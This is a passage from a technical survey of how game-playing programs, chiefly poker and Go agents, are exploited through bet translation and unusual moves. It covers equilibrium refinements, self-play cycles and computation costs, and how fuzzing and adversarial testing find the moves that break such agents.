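A less crude attacker used the same strategy as its victim and changed only the size of its bets, making them large with the top quarter of its hands and small with the rest. It won $5.42 a hand. The attacker needs to know only which bets the victim treats as the same, not how the victim plays, and Schnizlein and colleagues could estimate those groups of bets accurately within 100 hands.

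### Randomising the translation

The remedy, soft translation, chooses at random between the two nearest listed bets, favoring the closer one. This removes the sharp boundary that an opponent could exploit by betting just to one side of it. The attacker that ignored its cards went from winning $27.01 a hand to losing $5.66, and the other attacker's winnings fell from $5.42 to $1.50.

Randomising did not help against every opponent. An ordinary program whose list had a bet of 75% of the pot where the victim's had 100% won 7 cents a hand against soft translation and 1 cent against rounding. That difference is small enough to be noise, but it shows no sign of an improvement.

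Schnizlein and colleagues also computed the exploitability of eight lists in a version of Leduc poker. Soft translation was less exploitable with every list and from both seats. Against an opponent in the first seat, it reduced the losses of a program with the list fold, call, pot and all-in from $1.44 to 92 cents a hand.

In the same results, a program without the pot bet lost only $1.19 with rounding and 59 cents with soft translation, so the longer list was, surprisingly, worse against a first-seat opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm report a similar paradox in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, in which a program improves when its list includes poor actions and leaves out optimal ones.

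Their 2013 paper also introduced a better way to set the probabilities, called the pseudo-harmonic mapping. Measure every bet in pots, and let $A$ and $B$ be the listed bets just below and above the opponent's bet $x$. The program treats $x$ as $A$ with probability

$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. If the list has bets of 1 pot and 4 pots and the opponent bets 2 pots, then

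$$f(2) = \frac{(4-2)(1+1)}{(4-1)(1+2)} = \frac{4}{9}.$$

The program responds as if the opponent had bet the pot 4/9 of the time and as if the opponent had bet four times the pot 5/9 of the time. The 2009 method would choose each response half the time.

The reason for these odd-looking weights lies in bluffing. A player who bluffs with a bet of $x$ pots wins one pot if the opponent folds and loses $x$ if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls a fraction $c$ of the time, the bluff breaks even when $1 - c = cx$, which gives $c = 1/(1+x)$. That is 1/2 for a pot bet, 1/5 for a four-pot bet and 1/3 for a two-pot bet. With the weights above, the program's overall calling rate is

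$$\tfrac{4}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{5}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

which is exactly the rate that stops the two-pot bluff from making money. With an even split it would be 0.35, slightly too often. Real hands are messier, because more cards and bets may follow, and a blueprint's calling rates need not match this simple model.

Ganzfried and Sandholm found earlier mappings highly exploitable and theirs significantly less so. It also held its own against programs from the 2012 competition.

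### Playing the wrong pot

Claudico, a program that used this mapping, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015 and lost by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), written by one of Claudico's developers, describes two hands that translation ruined.

In the first, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit. It had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but it had treated a raise as smaller than it was and was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000, and it folded. A call would have been profitable if it won more than about a quarter of the time, and Claudico's cards would have won a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines.

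The key move in the second hand was a raise slightly below the smallest size on the list. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a good hand after putting in three quarters of its stack.

Ganzfried went through the log files with Doug Polk, one of the professionals, and they agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size in Claudico's calculations. Claudico had applied a sound strategy to the wrong situation. A formula that is right on average doesn't prevent this, because in any single hand the program has to use one wrong pot size or another. The error can also grow, because the program chooses its later bets as fractions of that wrong pot size.

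Some programs from the University of Alberta tried to correct the mismatch by making an extra bet that brought the real pot to the recorded size. As Ganzfried points out, this means making a bet the program would not otherwise make.

### How much could an opponent win?

Nobody could compute a best response in the full game, so Lisý and Bowling developed local best response, an approximation that takes little computation. It needs access to the program's strategy to determine what the program would do with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. It then plays ordinary hands against the program.

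1. At the start, every pair that the program could hold is equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, the method multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, and rescales. This is Bayes' rule.
3. To choose its own action, it deals out every possible set of remaining shared cards and calculates its chance of winning.
4. For each bet it considers, it works out how often the program would fold and what the bet would earn if neither player bet again.
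5. It picks the most profitable action, or folds if none is profitable.

When there is no bet to match, the value of betting $a$ into a pot $P$ is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)a\,],$$

where $f$ is the chance that the program folds and $w$ is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Say the pot is 100 and a bet of 100 makes the program fold 40% of the time, leaving a 40% chance of winning against the hands that remain. The bet is worth $40 + 0.6 \times (80 - 60) = 52$. If the chance of winning against all the program's hands is 50%, checking is worth 50, so the method bets.

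Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against four competition programs: Slumbot, Act1 and two versions of Alberta's Hyperborean. It won at least 3,180 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand from each program, with 97.5% confidence. A player who immediately folds every hand loses only 750 mbb per hand.

Most of these losses came from the way the programs grouped cards, which made them play different hands in the same way, rather than from unlisted bets. Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb when local best response could bet only the pot or all-in, sizes that Slumbot's list almost always contained. Allowing local best response 56 sizes, from a twentieth of the pot up to all-in, did not increase the loss.

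To isolate the effect of the betting list, Lisý and Bowling tested a program that did not group cards and listed only fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. An exact best response limited to this list could win only 90 mbb. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 mbb when the program used rounding and 1,981 when it used soft translation. With only the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, it still won 1,849 against rounding.

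Randomising therefore removed less than a fifth of the loss here, although in 2009 it had turned a $27 loss into a profit. The 2009 attackers specifically exploited the boundaries between listed bets. Local best response searches for any profitable bet, and it finds many against a program that is using the strategy for the wrong pot.

These figures are lower bounds on how much a program can lose, and sometimes poor ones. Local best response looks only one action ahead, and it often does better if it only checks and calls for the first two rounds. Against the 2013 Hyperborean, it won 619 mbb when it used 56 bet sizes from the start and 5,062 mbb when it checked and called for the first two rounds. Against the program with ungrouped cards, it lost 536 mbb when limited to the program's own list of bet sizes, although an exact best response would have won 90 mbb.

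### Solving the hand again

Claudico already avoided translation errors on the river by solving the rest of the hand afresh from the true pot. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) extended the idea to bets missing from the program's model of the game. Their program adds the actual bet to the model and computes a reply during play.

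A subgame is the part of the game still to come. In chess, a program can analyse it without considering how the position arose. Poker is harder because the cards are hidden, which Brown and Sandholm illustrate with a coin toss that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents for heads or losing 50 cents for tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

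Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time, because player 1 then does equally well by selling or by allowing a guess. If the sale prices for heads and tails are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game has not changed. The correct play in one part of the game therefore depends on what the opponent could have earned in another.

The simplest method ignores this and assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, which is a mathematical form of assuming a sensible opponent. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe. In the coin example, the blueprint tells player 1 to allow a guess on three quarters of heads and half of tails. Heads is then more likely when a guess is allowed, so the method makes player 2 always guess heads. Player 1 can depart from the blueprint by selling every head and allowing a guess only on tails, and so win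 a dollar on every guess.

It often worked well anyway. In one reduced poker game, it lowered exploitability from 165 to 38 mbb, but with a finer grouping of cards, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb.

The safer methods model the opponent as having a choice, for each hand it might hold, between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff. The payoff is an estimate of what that hand could have earned if the opponent had kept to the listed bets. The program then looks for replies that leave the opponent no better off for having made the unlisted bet. The solving is called nested because the program repeats this process whenever the opponent makes another unlisted bet.

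A blueprint strategy doesn't have to be excellent to give good estimates of the payoffs. In one test, a model 0.02% of the size of the full game estimated the second player's expected winnings at 35 mbb, close to the correct 37. Its strategies were much weaker than that estimate suggests, since an opponent could beat them by 112 mbb in one seat and 21 mbb in the other.

Brown and Sandholm compared nested solving with translation in a shortened game that ended after the flop betting. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but the other player's model left out the 0.75 bet. The second player was exploitable for 1,465 mbb with translation using the pseudo-harmonic mapping, and for between 119 and 150 mbb with nested solving, depending on the version.

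These figures are exact, but they cover only one missing bet, halfway between two listed ones. Even this narrow gap made the translating player lose a striking amount.

Computing a new solution in response to an unlisted bet takes less time if the program starts just after the bet than if it starts just before it. Starting just before an unlisted opening bet would mean solving the entire game again.

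Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used nested solving to answer every bet from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals by 147 mbb a hand over 120,000 hands. The result doesn't show how much of the margin came from nested solving, because Libratus also had a new blueprint.

### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

Translation is mostly no longer used. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) made fresh solving practical even early in a hand by having the program look only part of the way ahead. Programs could then play without a precomputed strategy or translation. By 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* described methods based on abstraction as "now mostly obsolete" and compared them to playing chess by matching each position to one in a simplified version of the game.

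Solvers still use abstraction, though. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes the strongest poker systems as combining equilibrium computation, abstraction and real-time subgame solving, which recent work has made possible on desktop computers. It also cites a 2024 system that learns which bets to include.

The paper introduces a new way to group cards. A language model identifies features that matter in a hand, such as how close the hand is to the best possible one, and scores every hand on them. On two public test endgames, this method reduced exploitability by up to 62% compared with grouping by expected strength.

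When a program solves the game afresh after an opponent's bet, its model includes that exact bet, but the bets that might follow can still come from a short list. *GPU-CFR* (2026), a fast solver for graphics processors, includes a test subgame for the river in which players can bet only half the pot or the full pot, and cannot raise.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, do not use a fixed list of bet sizes. Their network outputs several bell curves over bet sizes, each with its own centre, width and weight, and draws a bet from them. The curves move during self-play, so the program practises against many sizes that a fixed list would leave out. This also addresses the fourth assumption, that new positions look like those from training. Kubíček and colleagues note that a program trained with one list can meet unfamiliar states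 just by playing a program trained with another.

After four days of training on one graphics processor, the program was about even with the latest Slumbot, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb over 900,000 hands. Local best response lost about 1,620 mbb against it, after winning thousands from the 2016 programs. That is encouraging, but it does not rule out a better attack. The program did not use subgame solving, though Kubíček and colleagues say its method could be combined with it.

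### A new answer or a familiar one

As in poker, programs for other games can respond to a strange move either by computing an answer to the actual situation or by mapping it to a familiar one and accepting the error. A gomoku program that records a distant stone but leaves it out of its analysis does the second, since it plays on as if the opponent had passed.

How much the error harms the program's play depends partly on whether the program keeps a record of the real situation. Claudico could recover on the river because it still had the true pot size to give to its solver. In the earlier rounds, it kept using the translated pot size.

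## Does an equilibrium strategy protect against every move?

The strongest poker programs try to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, note that in a two-player zero-sum game this amounts to both players using strategies with the best possible worst case. If $\pi^*$ is such a strategy, then for every opponent strategy $\sigma$

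$$v(\pi^*,\sigma) \ge \min_{\sigma'} v(\pi^*,\sigma') = v^*.$$

The minimum is taken over every opponent strategy $\sigma$ that the rules allow, including those nobody has seen before. For example, a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. If a program played an exact equilibrium strategy, no unusual move could push its average score below the minimax value.

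The guarantee applies to average results, so an equilibrium poker player can still lose a hand or a whole match. It also holds only in games between exactly two players with opposed interests. Even then, the guaranteed value may be low. In the gomoku variants that Allis and colleagues solved, the first player can always win, so the second player's value is −1, the lowest possible score. Every strategy for the second player, even resigning at once, therefore meets the guarantee.

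### Wasting a gift

A small game shows the difference between a harmless error and a dangerous one. The opponent picks A or B. A ends the game with a score of 0. After B, the program picks x, y or z and scores 5, 1 or −10 respectively. A sensible opponent picks A, so the value of the game is 0.

| Program's reply to B | Score if the opponent picks A | Score if the opponent picks B | Worst case | Exploitability |
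|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Replying with y is foolish, since it gives up four of the five points that x earns, but it is still an exact equilibrium strategy because the program can't end up below 0. Even a program that picks x two thirds of the time and z one third of the time plays an equilibrium strategy, because its average after B is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 5 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 = 0$.

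A program that always picks z loses 10 points a game to anyone who keeps choosing B, but the problem may be hard to detect in training. If B comes up once in a million training games, replying with z instead of x lowers the average score by 15/1,000,000, or 0.000015 points a game. In a real game, where scores vary by a point or so, the average over a million games is uncertain by about 0.001 points, nearly 70 times as much.

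Self-play could produce such a program even if the program once answered B correctly. Early on, both sides try everything, and the program learns to answer B with x. The opponent is a copy of the program, so it learns too, and it starts to avoid B. From then on the program gets almost no practice at answering B, while training on other positions keeps changing the network's weights. The reply can drift to z and stay there, because the opponent rarely plays B and so rarely exposes the mistake.

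*Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that an equilibrium strategy can fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 can quit or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 should quit, so any guess player 2 plans is part of an equilibrium. If player 1 makes the offer anyway, guessing "not the ace" wins about $981 on average, and guessing "the ace" wins about $19.

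The standard way to compute a minimax strategy for a game with hidden information is linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* reports that the resulting strategies can be irrational in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

### Good play after a mistake

Game theorists have proposed stricter kinds of equilibrium, called refinements, to rule out replies like y. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced an early one, subgame perfect equilibrium, in 1965. It requires the players' strategies to be in equilibrium in every subgame, including those that neither player should ever reach. The program's choice after B is a subgame, and x is the only best choice there, so y is ruled out.

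Subgame perfection works well in chess or Go, where both players see everything. It rules out far fewer bad moves when information is hidden, because a subgame in this strict sense must begin at a point where the player to move knows the exact position. Farina and Sandholm's *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* gives an example in which the opponent can make either of two mistakes and the player cannot tell which one was made. One reply earns 5 after either mistake, and the other earns 0 or 1. Subgame perfection allows the worse reply because no subgame begins at the point where the player chooses between them.

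Selten returned to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature. His new definition assumes that both players sometimes make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, so they choose every available move with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these altered games as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one such equilibrium.

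In the small game, the opponent must now pick B with probability $\varepsilon$, and the program must give y and z at least $\varepsilon$ each. If it favours x, its average after B is

$$5(1-2\varepsilon) + \varepsilon - 10\varepsilon = 5 - 19\varepsilon,$$

which is 4.81 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If it favours y, the average is only 0.93. Since B now happens, the difference counts, and x is the only reply left in the limit.

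Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium adds the requirement that worse mistakes be rarer. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) computes a version in which the program could play x, y and z in the proportions $1 : \varepsilon : \varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the program would pick z about once in 10,000 visits to B.

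A player may also have to allow for its own future mistakes. In an example from Ganzfried, a player can take one point immediately or continue and then choose between one point and none. Under Selten's definition, it takes the point immediately because it might choose none by mistake later. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, another refinement, a player assumes it will make no more mistakes of its own, so either choice is fine. Farina and Sandholm go further and assume that only the opponent makes mistakes. They call the result a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium and intend it for a program that carries out its chosen moves reliably.

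Requiring every whole sequence of moves, instead of every single move, to have probability at least $\varepsilon$ can make a player keep choosing a bad move. In an example by Farina and Sandholm, a player should almost never enter a certain branch, but each of the two sequences through it must have probability at least $\varepsilon$. The player does best by entering just often enough to meet both minimums and splitting evenly between the two continuations, although one scores 1 and the other −2. Once in the branch, the player therefore chooses the bad continuation half the time, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. Requiring only $\varepsilon^2$ for a sequence of two moves, $\varepsilon^3$ for three, and so on, avoids the problem.

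An easier fix would be to ban dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This works for Guess-the-Ace but not for a variant in Farina's notes, where player 1 may still hand over the $1,000 after a wrong guess. Guessing "the ace" is still a bad choice in that variant, but it is not dominated, because it would be the better guess if player 1 handed over the money only after that particular error.

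### What refinements cost

In games where both players see everything, a program can work backwards from the final positions, choosing the best move at each point. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives a procedure of this kind that finds a proper equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the game tree.

For two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, Ganzfried lists eight equilibrium refinements that researchers could already compute in polynomial time, and adds a ninth. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. However, the input is the whole game tree, and the tree for no-limit hold'em is far too large to write out.

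Even for small trees, the calculations are hard to do both accurately and quickly. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm explain in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that earlier methods needed values of $\varepsilon$ so small that rounding errors ruined the answer, while exact arithmetic was far too slow. Their 2018 algorithm solves the game with a larger $\varepsilon$, then checks whether the solution would keep its form as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If it would not, the algorithm halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again. This solved games with tens of thousands of nodes in a few minutes. They also note that the poker program Libratus used no refinement.

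Farina and Sandholm later tried a river endgame from the Libratus match, with fewer bets to choose from than Libratus had. The endgame still had 21.6 million possible endings. The one-sided refinement took about 20 minutes for one seat and 10 for the other. The ordinary quasi-perfect calculation failed for one seat, and Selten's version failed for both. Overall, refined strategies took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as ordinary equilibria.

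To measure the benefit, they played refined and ordinary equilibrium strategies against imperfect opponents taken from various stages of a self-play run. The refined strategies usually earned more, but in the dice game Liar's Dice an ordinary equilibrium sometimes did better, since a standard solver can happen to choose good replies. They did not test human opponents, whose mistakes may be quite different.

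Refinements are more immediately useful when a program solves part of a game during play, as Libratus did. A safe method solves an artificial game in which the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a program can solve this artificial game exactly and still play badly in the real one.

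In their example, the opponent secretly picks heads or tails. The program can guess, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or forfeit and score −1. It should guess each side half the time, for an average of 0.5. Its blueprint instead forfeits half the time and guesses heads otherwise, which averages −0.5 against tails. The opponent's fixed payoffs come from this blueprint, so any strategy that makes the opponent willing to take them is an equilibrium of the artificial game. The blueprint is therefore an equilibrium of that game, even though it forfeits half the time.

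The actual opponent can't take a fixed payoff and leave, so a gift that the program wastes in the artificial game becomes a real loss. Kubíček and colleagues make the opponent enter the subgame with a small probability, so the program has to reply sensibly there. On standard test games, this reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases and took only a little more computation.

### When self-play goes round in circles

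Programs for larger games usually rely on self-play instead of solving the game exactly. Certain idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, as Wang and colleagues note, but ordinary self-play may not. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that always learns to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version loses every game to the next, so they all have an exploitability of 1, and more training doesn't lower it.

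In fictitious play, each new version responds to the average of all earlier ones. That average converges to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Averaging the versions from the simple cycle does not always produce an equilibrium. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The simple cycle still spends a third of its time on each, and an opponent who always throws rock gains an average of a third of a point per round against that even mixture.

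Even with fictitious play, the guarantee covers only the average strategy. The latest strategy can be a single throw that loses every time to the right reply. The classic guarantee for counterfactual regret minimisation, a common self-play method for poker, is also for the average strategy. Some newer methods have guarantees for the final strategy too. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) cites one by Bernasconi and colleagues, designed for Selten's trembling-hand refinement.

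Strategies are hard to average when they are represented by neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their strategies and may produce a network that does not play sensibly. A team could store the old networks and draw one at random for each game, or train a new network to imitate the mixture, but using only the last network loses the guarantee.

The convergence proofs also assume accurate responses at every decision, but a network only approximates them. Its errors can be small on average but large after a move like B.

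Training an agent against an attacker does not always make it robust. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) give examples in which such training never converges, whether the two sides learn in turn or at the same time. They make the attacker learn much faster than the agent, so that each small change to the agent is tested against a nearly worst-case opponent. They prove that this method converges to the most robust policy. In tests on Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and simulated sumo wrestling, it was more stable and robust than self-play and fictitious play.

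Liu and colleagues also observe that robustness is a weaker requirement than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, both the attacker and the defender must be unexploitable, but robustness requires this only of the defender.

### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that strong players seldom form cycles in the games people enjoy. If so, cycles would be less of a problem for self-play once it reached a high level. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling among players of similar skill. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards both perfect play and the worst possible play.

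Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each player can place stones on its own half of the board, and the order of the placements can encode an identity number about 1,000 bits long. Each player then looks up in a shared table which identity should win, and the player with the other identity resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the identities. These strategies all play very badly by normal standards, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top.

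The evidence that cycles shrink as play gets stronger comes from experiments. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled about 1,000 search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They computed an equilibrium of the contest among these programs, grouped the ones it used, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means that many styles are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. The largest groups had middling strength. However, they tested Go only on a 3 by 3 board, and their samples covered a tiny fraction of the possible strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct ones.

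They also simulated training, replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but populations above a certain size reached the strongest programs in almost every experiment.

Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycling at middle ratings.

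The strongest counterexample comes from Wang and colleagues, whose adversary beats a superhuman Go program but loses to amateurs. Czarnecki's own grouping method would put the program and an amateur in separate groups if they were the only players in the sample. If the adversary is added, and it reliably beats the program, the program reliably beats the amateur, and the amateur reliably beats the adversary, then the equilibrium uses all three and the method puts them in the same group.

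Both findings can be right. Cycles may well be rare among people on a chess server, who are mostly trying to play well, and among the search programs, which were not designed to beat one particular opponent. Superhuman programs may also be a long way below perfect play, where the spinning top is supposed to be narrowest. But an attacker can pit a program against a player from outside the sample, so the spinning top is poor evidence that a strong program is hard to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles may affect learning algorithms more than people, and mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

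### Putting a price on thinking

The minimax theorem treats a strategy as a complete list of replies that a player can use without spending time or computing resources. It does not cover a program that runs out of memory while looking for its reply. The crashes of the five-in-a-row programs in 1997 did not contradict the theorem, because a crashed program is no longer carrying out a strategy.

A time limit can even reverse the order of x and y. Suppose a player who takes more than 10 seconds forfeits and scores −20, and the program can look up y instantly but needs 12 seconds to find x. A program that searches for x then has an exploitability of 20, while one that uses y has an exploitability of 0.

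*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) makes computation part of the game. Players choose machines instead of strategies, and each player's payoff depends on the machines' moves and on their complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or program length. Earlier work by Abraham Neyman had limited players to simple machines, and Ariel Rubinstein had penalized them for the number of internal states. Halpern and Pass also let complexity depend on the input, which matters here because a program may be fast on most positions and very slow on one.

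Their opening example is a game for one player, who must decide whether a large odd number is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. Under ordinary theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. But if the computation costs more than $1, the player should decline. Always guessing "not prime" would lose about $27 on average for numbers around $2^{100}$, because about 3% of odd numbers that size are prime.

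A player's payoff can also depend on the other machine's complexity, so the framework can describe a tournament in which an opponent's crash counts as a win. The distant stone of 1997 is an excellent move in such a tournament because it can make the opponent crash.

An equilibrium may not exist when computation reduces a player's payoff. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, a fixed throw reduces the payoff by 1 and a random one reduces it by 2. Against any opponent, some fixed throw does at least as well as randomising before these penalties and has the smaller penalty, so neither player will randomise. Two fixed throws can't be in equilibrium either, since at least one player would gain by switching. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) notes that an equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising carries no penalty and all the relevant probabilities are computable.

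A time limit alone can have the same effect. A machine that generates randomness by tossing a coin cannot give each of three throws a probability of exactly one third in a fixed number of tosses. It can toss twice, assign a throw to each of three of the four possible outcomes, and toss twice again if it gets the fourth. After ten tries, the chance that it still has no throw is below one in a million, so the lack of an exact equilibrium hardly matters in practice.

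New equilibria can appear when using memory lowers a player's payoff. In the standard equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, both players defect in every round. A player facing tit-for-tat could gain by defecting only in the last round, but it would have to count the rounds. If later rewards are worth less than earlier ones and the game is long enough, this gain is smaller than the penalty for the extra memory, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

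Halpern and Pass admit that almost any behaviour can be made to look rational if the alternatives carry a large enough penalty for computation, so the framework is informative only when the penalties are realistic. They also assume that the players know the penalty for running each machine on each input, and they set no penalty for finding the best machine. They can extend the model to players who are unsure of the running times, but someone still has to think of the possibility that a single stone could use up all the memory, which the programmers of 1997 evidently had not done.

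## How are the moves that break an agent found?

An evolutionary algorithm found the distant stone of 1997 by luck, as it tried strange openings and kept the ones that won. Testers now look for such moves deliberately, with methods that differ mainly in what information they need about the victim. An opponent that plays at random needs none, while the strongest attacks run the victim's own neural network hundreds of times before each move.

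### Random moves and simple rules

A random opponent takes only a few lines of code to write, and it makes moves that no sensible player would consider. Wang and colleagues wrote one for Go, along with three opponents that follow simple rules. The first plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as it can, the second fills the board in a spiral from the outside, and the third mirrors its opponent's last move across the diagonal.

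Some of these crude players did surprisingly well against a strong KataGo network that moved without searching. The edge player won 45% of its games as White, mostly because White gets bonus points for moving second. An earlier network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to both the edge player and the random one. These attacks mostly stopped working once either network could search just four positions per move.

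Playing random opponents without a failure is only limited evidence that an agent is robust. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each game, it gets through $N$ games without failing with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is about 5% when $p = 3/N$. So 3,000 games without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.1% against random opponents.

A deliberate attacker could still win every game. Suppose a gomoku program loses to one particular sequence of ten moves. With about 225 choices for each move, a random player has one chance in $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ of playing that sequence. At a million games a second, a random player would need about ten billion years to find it.

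### Changing the starting position

Fuzz testing makes random changes more systematically. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), the tester usually starts with ordinary inputs, mutates them and watches for failures. For a policy, the input is normally a starting situation. Researchers in this field call any bad outcome, such as a robot falling over, a "crash", even when the software keeps running.

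Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced a method that needs to see only the situations the agent passes through and the reward it earns:

1. Collect random starting situations.
2. Nudge each one slightly and measure how much the agent's total reward changes relative to the size of the nudge. A large change suggests a fragile spot.
3. Pick a start, favouring the fragile ones, mutate it, check that it is still realistic, and let the agent play.
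4. If the agent fails, record that start.
5. Otherwise, keep the start for more mutation if the agent earned less than before or went through an unfamiliar series of situations.

In 12-hour runs, this method found 598 failures across five systems, which drove cars, kept aircraft apart, steered cooperating agents and made a two-legged robot walk. To test whether isolated odd decisions were enough to cause collisions, Pang and colleagues also forced a driving agent to steer hard left or right at random moments. Interfering with 1% of its decisions caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and interfering with half of them caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. The agent usually recovered from a strange decision, but some starting situations led it into a series of bad ones.

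Some starting positions are hopeless, so a failure is the agent's fault only if it could have done better. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) covers work in which a policy counts as having a bug if another policy does better from the same situation. Another approach is to make the task easier and see whether the agent does worse. In freestyle gomoku, for example, an extra stone never hurts the player who receives it. If a program rates a position as won for a player, then as lost after that player receives a free stone, at least one rating must be wrong. The tester can detect this error without knowing which rating is wrong.

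*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with plain random testing. It counted a failure only when a second, independently trained agent succeeded from the same start. This rule is cautious because it excludes any weakness that the two agents share.

The methods included an updated version of MDPFuzz, because a replication had found that simpler rules often beat the original's measure of unfamiliarity. CureFuzz favours situations that a separate network finds novel, and SeqDivFuzz stops tests that resemble earlier ones. QDFuzz looks for failures that differ from one another, while G-Model uses a generative network to invent starting situations. These are the average numbers of distinct failures each found in 12 hours:

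| Method | Car climbing a hill | Walking robot | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it was fast. It ran about 445,000 tests on the walking robot, compared with 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz. In the driving simulator, every method ran only around 2,000 tests, so choosing tests well mattered more. The driving results are the least certain because MDPFuzz's count varied by 55% from run to run.

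A high failure count can also mean that a method found the same problem many times. MDPFuzz's driving failures fell into two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. The methods hardly ever found failures from the same starting situations, so finding no failures with one method is weak evidence that another would find none.

These tasks had no opponent trying to win. A tester could apply the same methods to a board game by adding or moving stones, but would then have to check that an opponent could bring about the resulting position.

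### Inviting the public to try

Human players see only what an agent does, but they can guess at its weakness and test the guess in the next game. People beat OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot this way in 2017, after a leading player, Sumail, had called it "unbeatable". According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, players at that year's world championship, The International, played over 1,000 games against the bot, trying to win by any means possible, and found three kinds of attack that worked.

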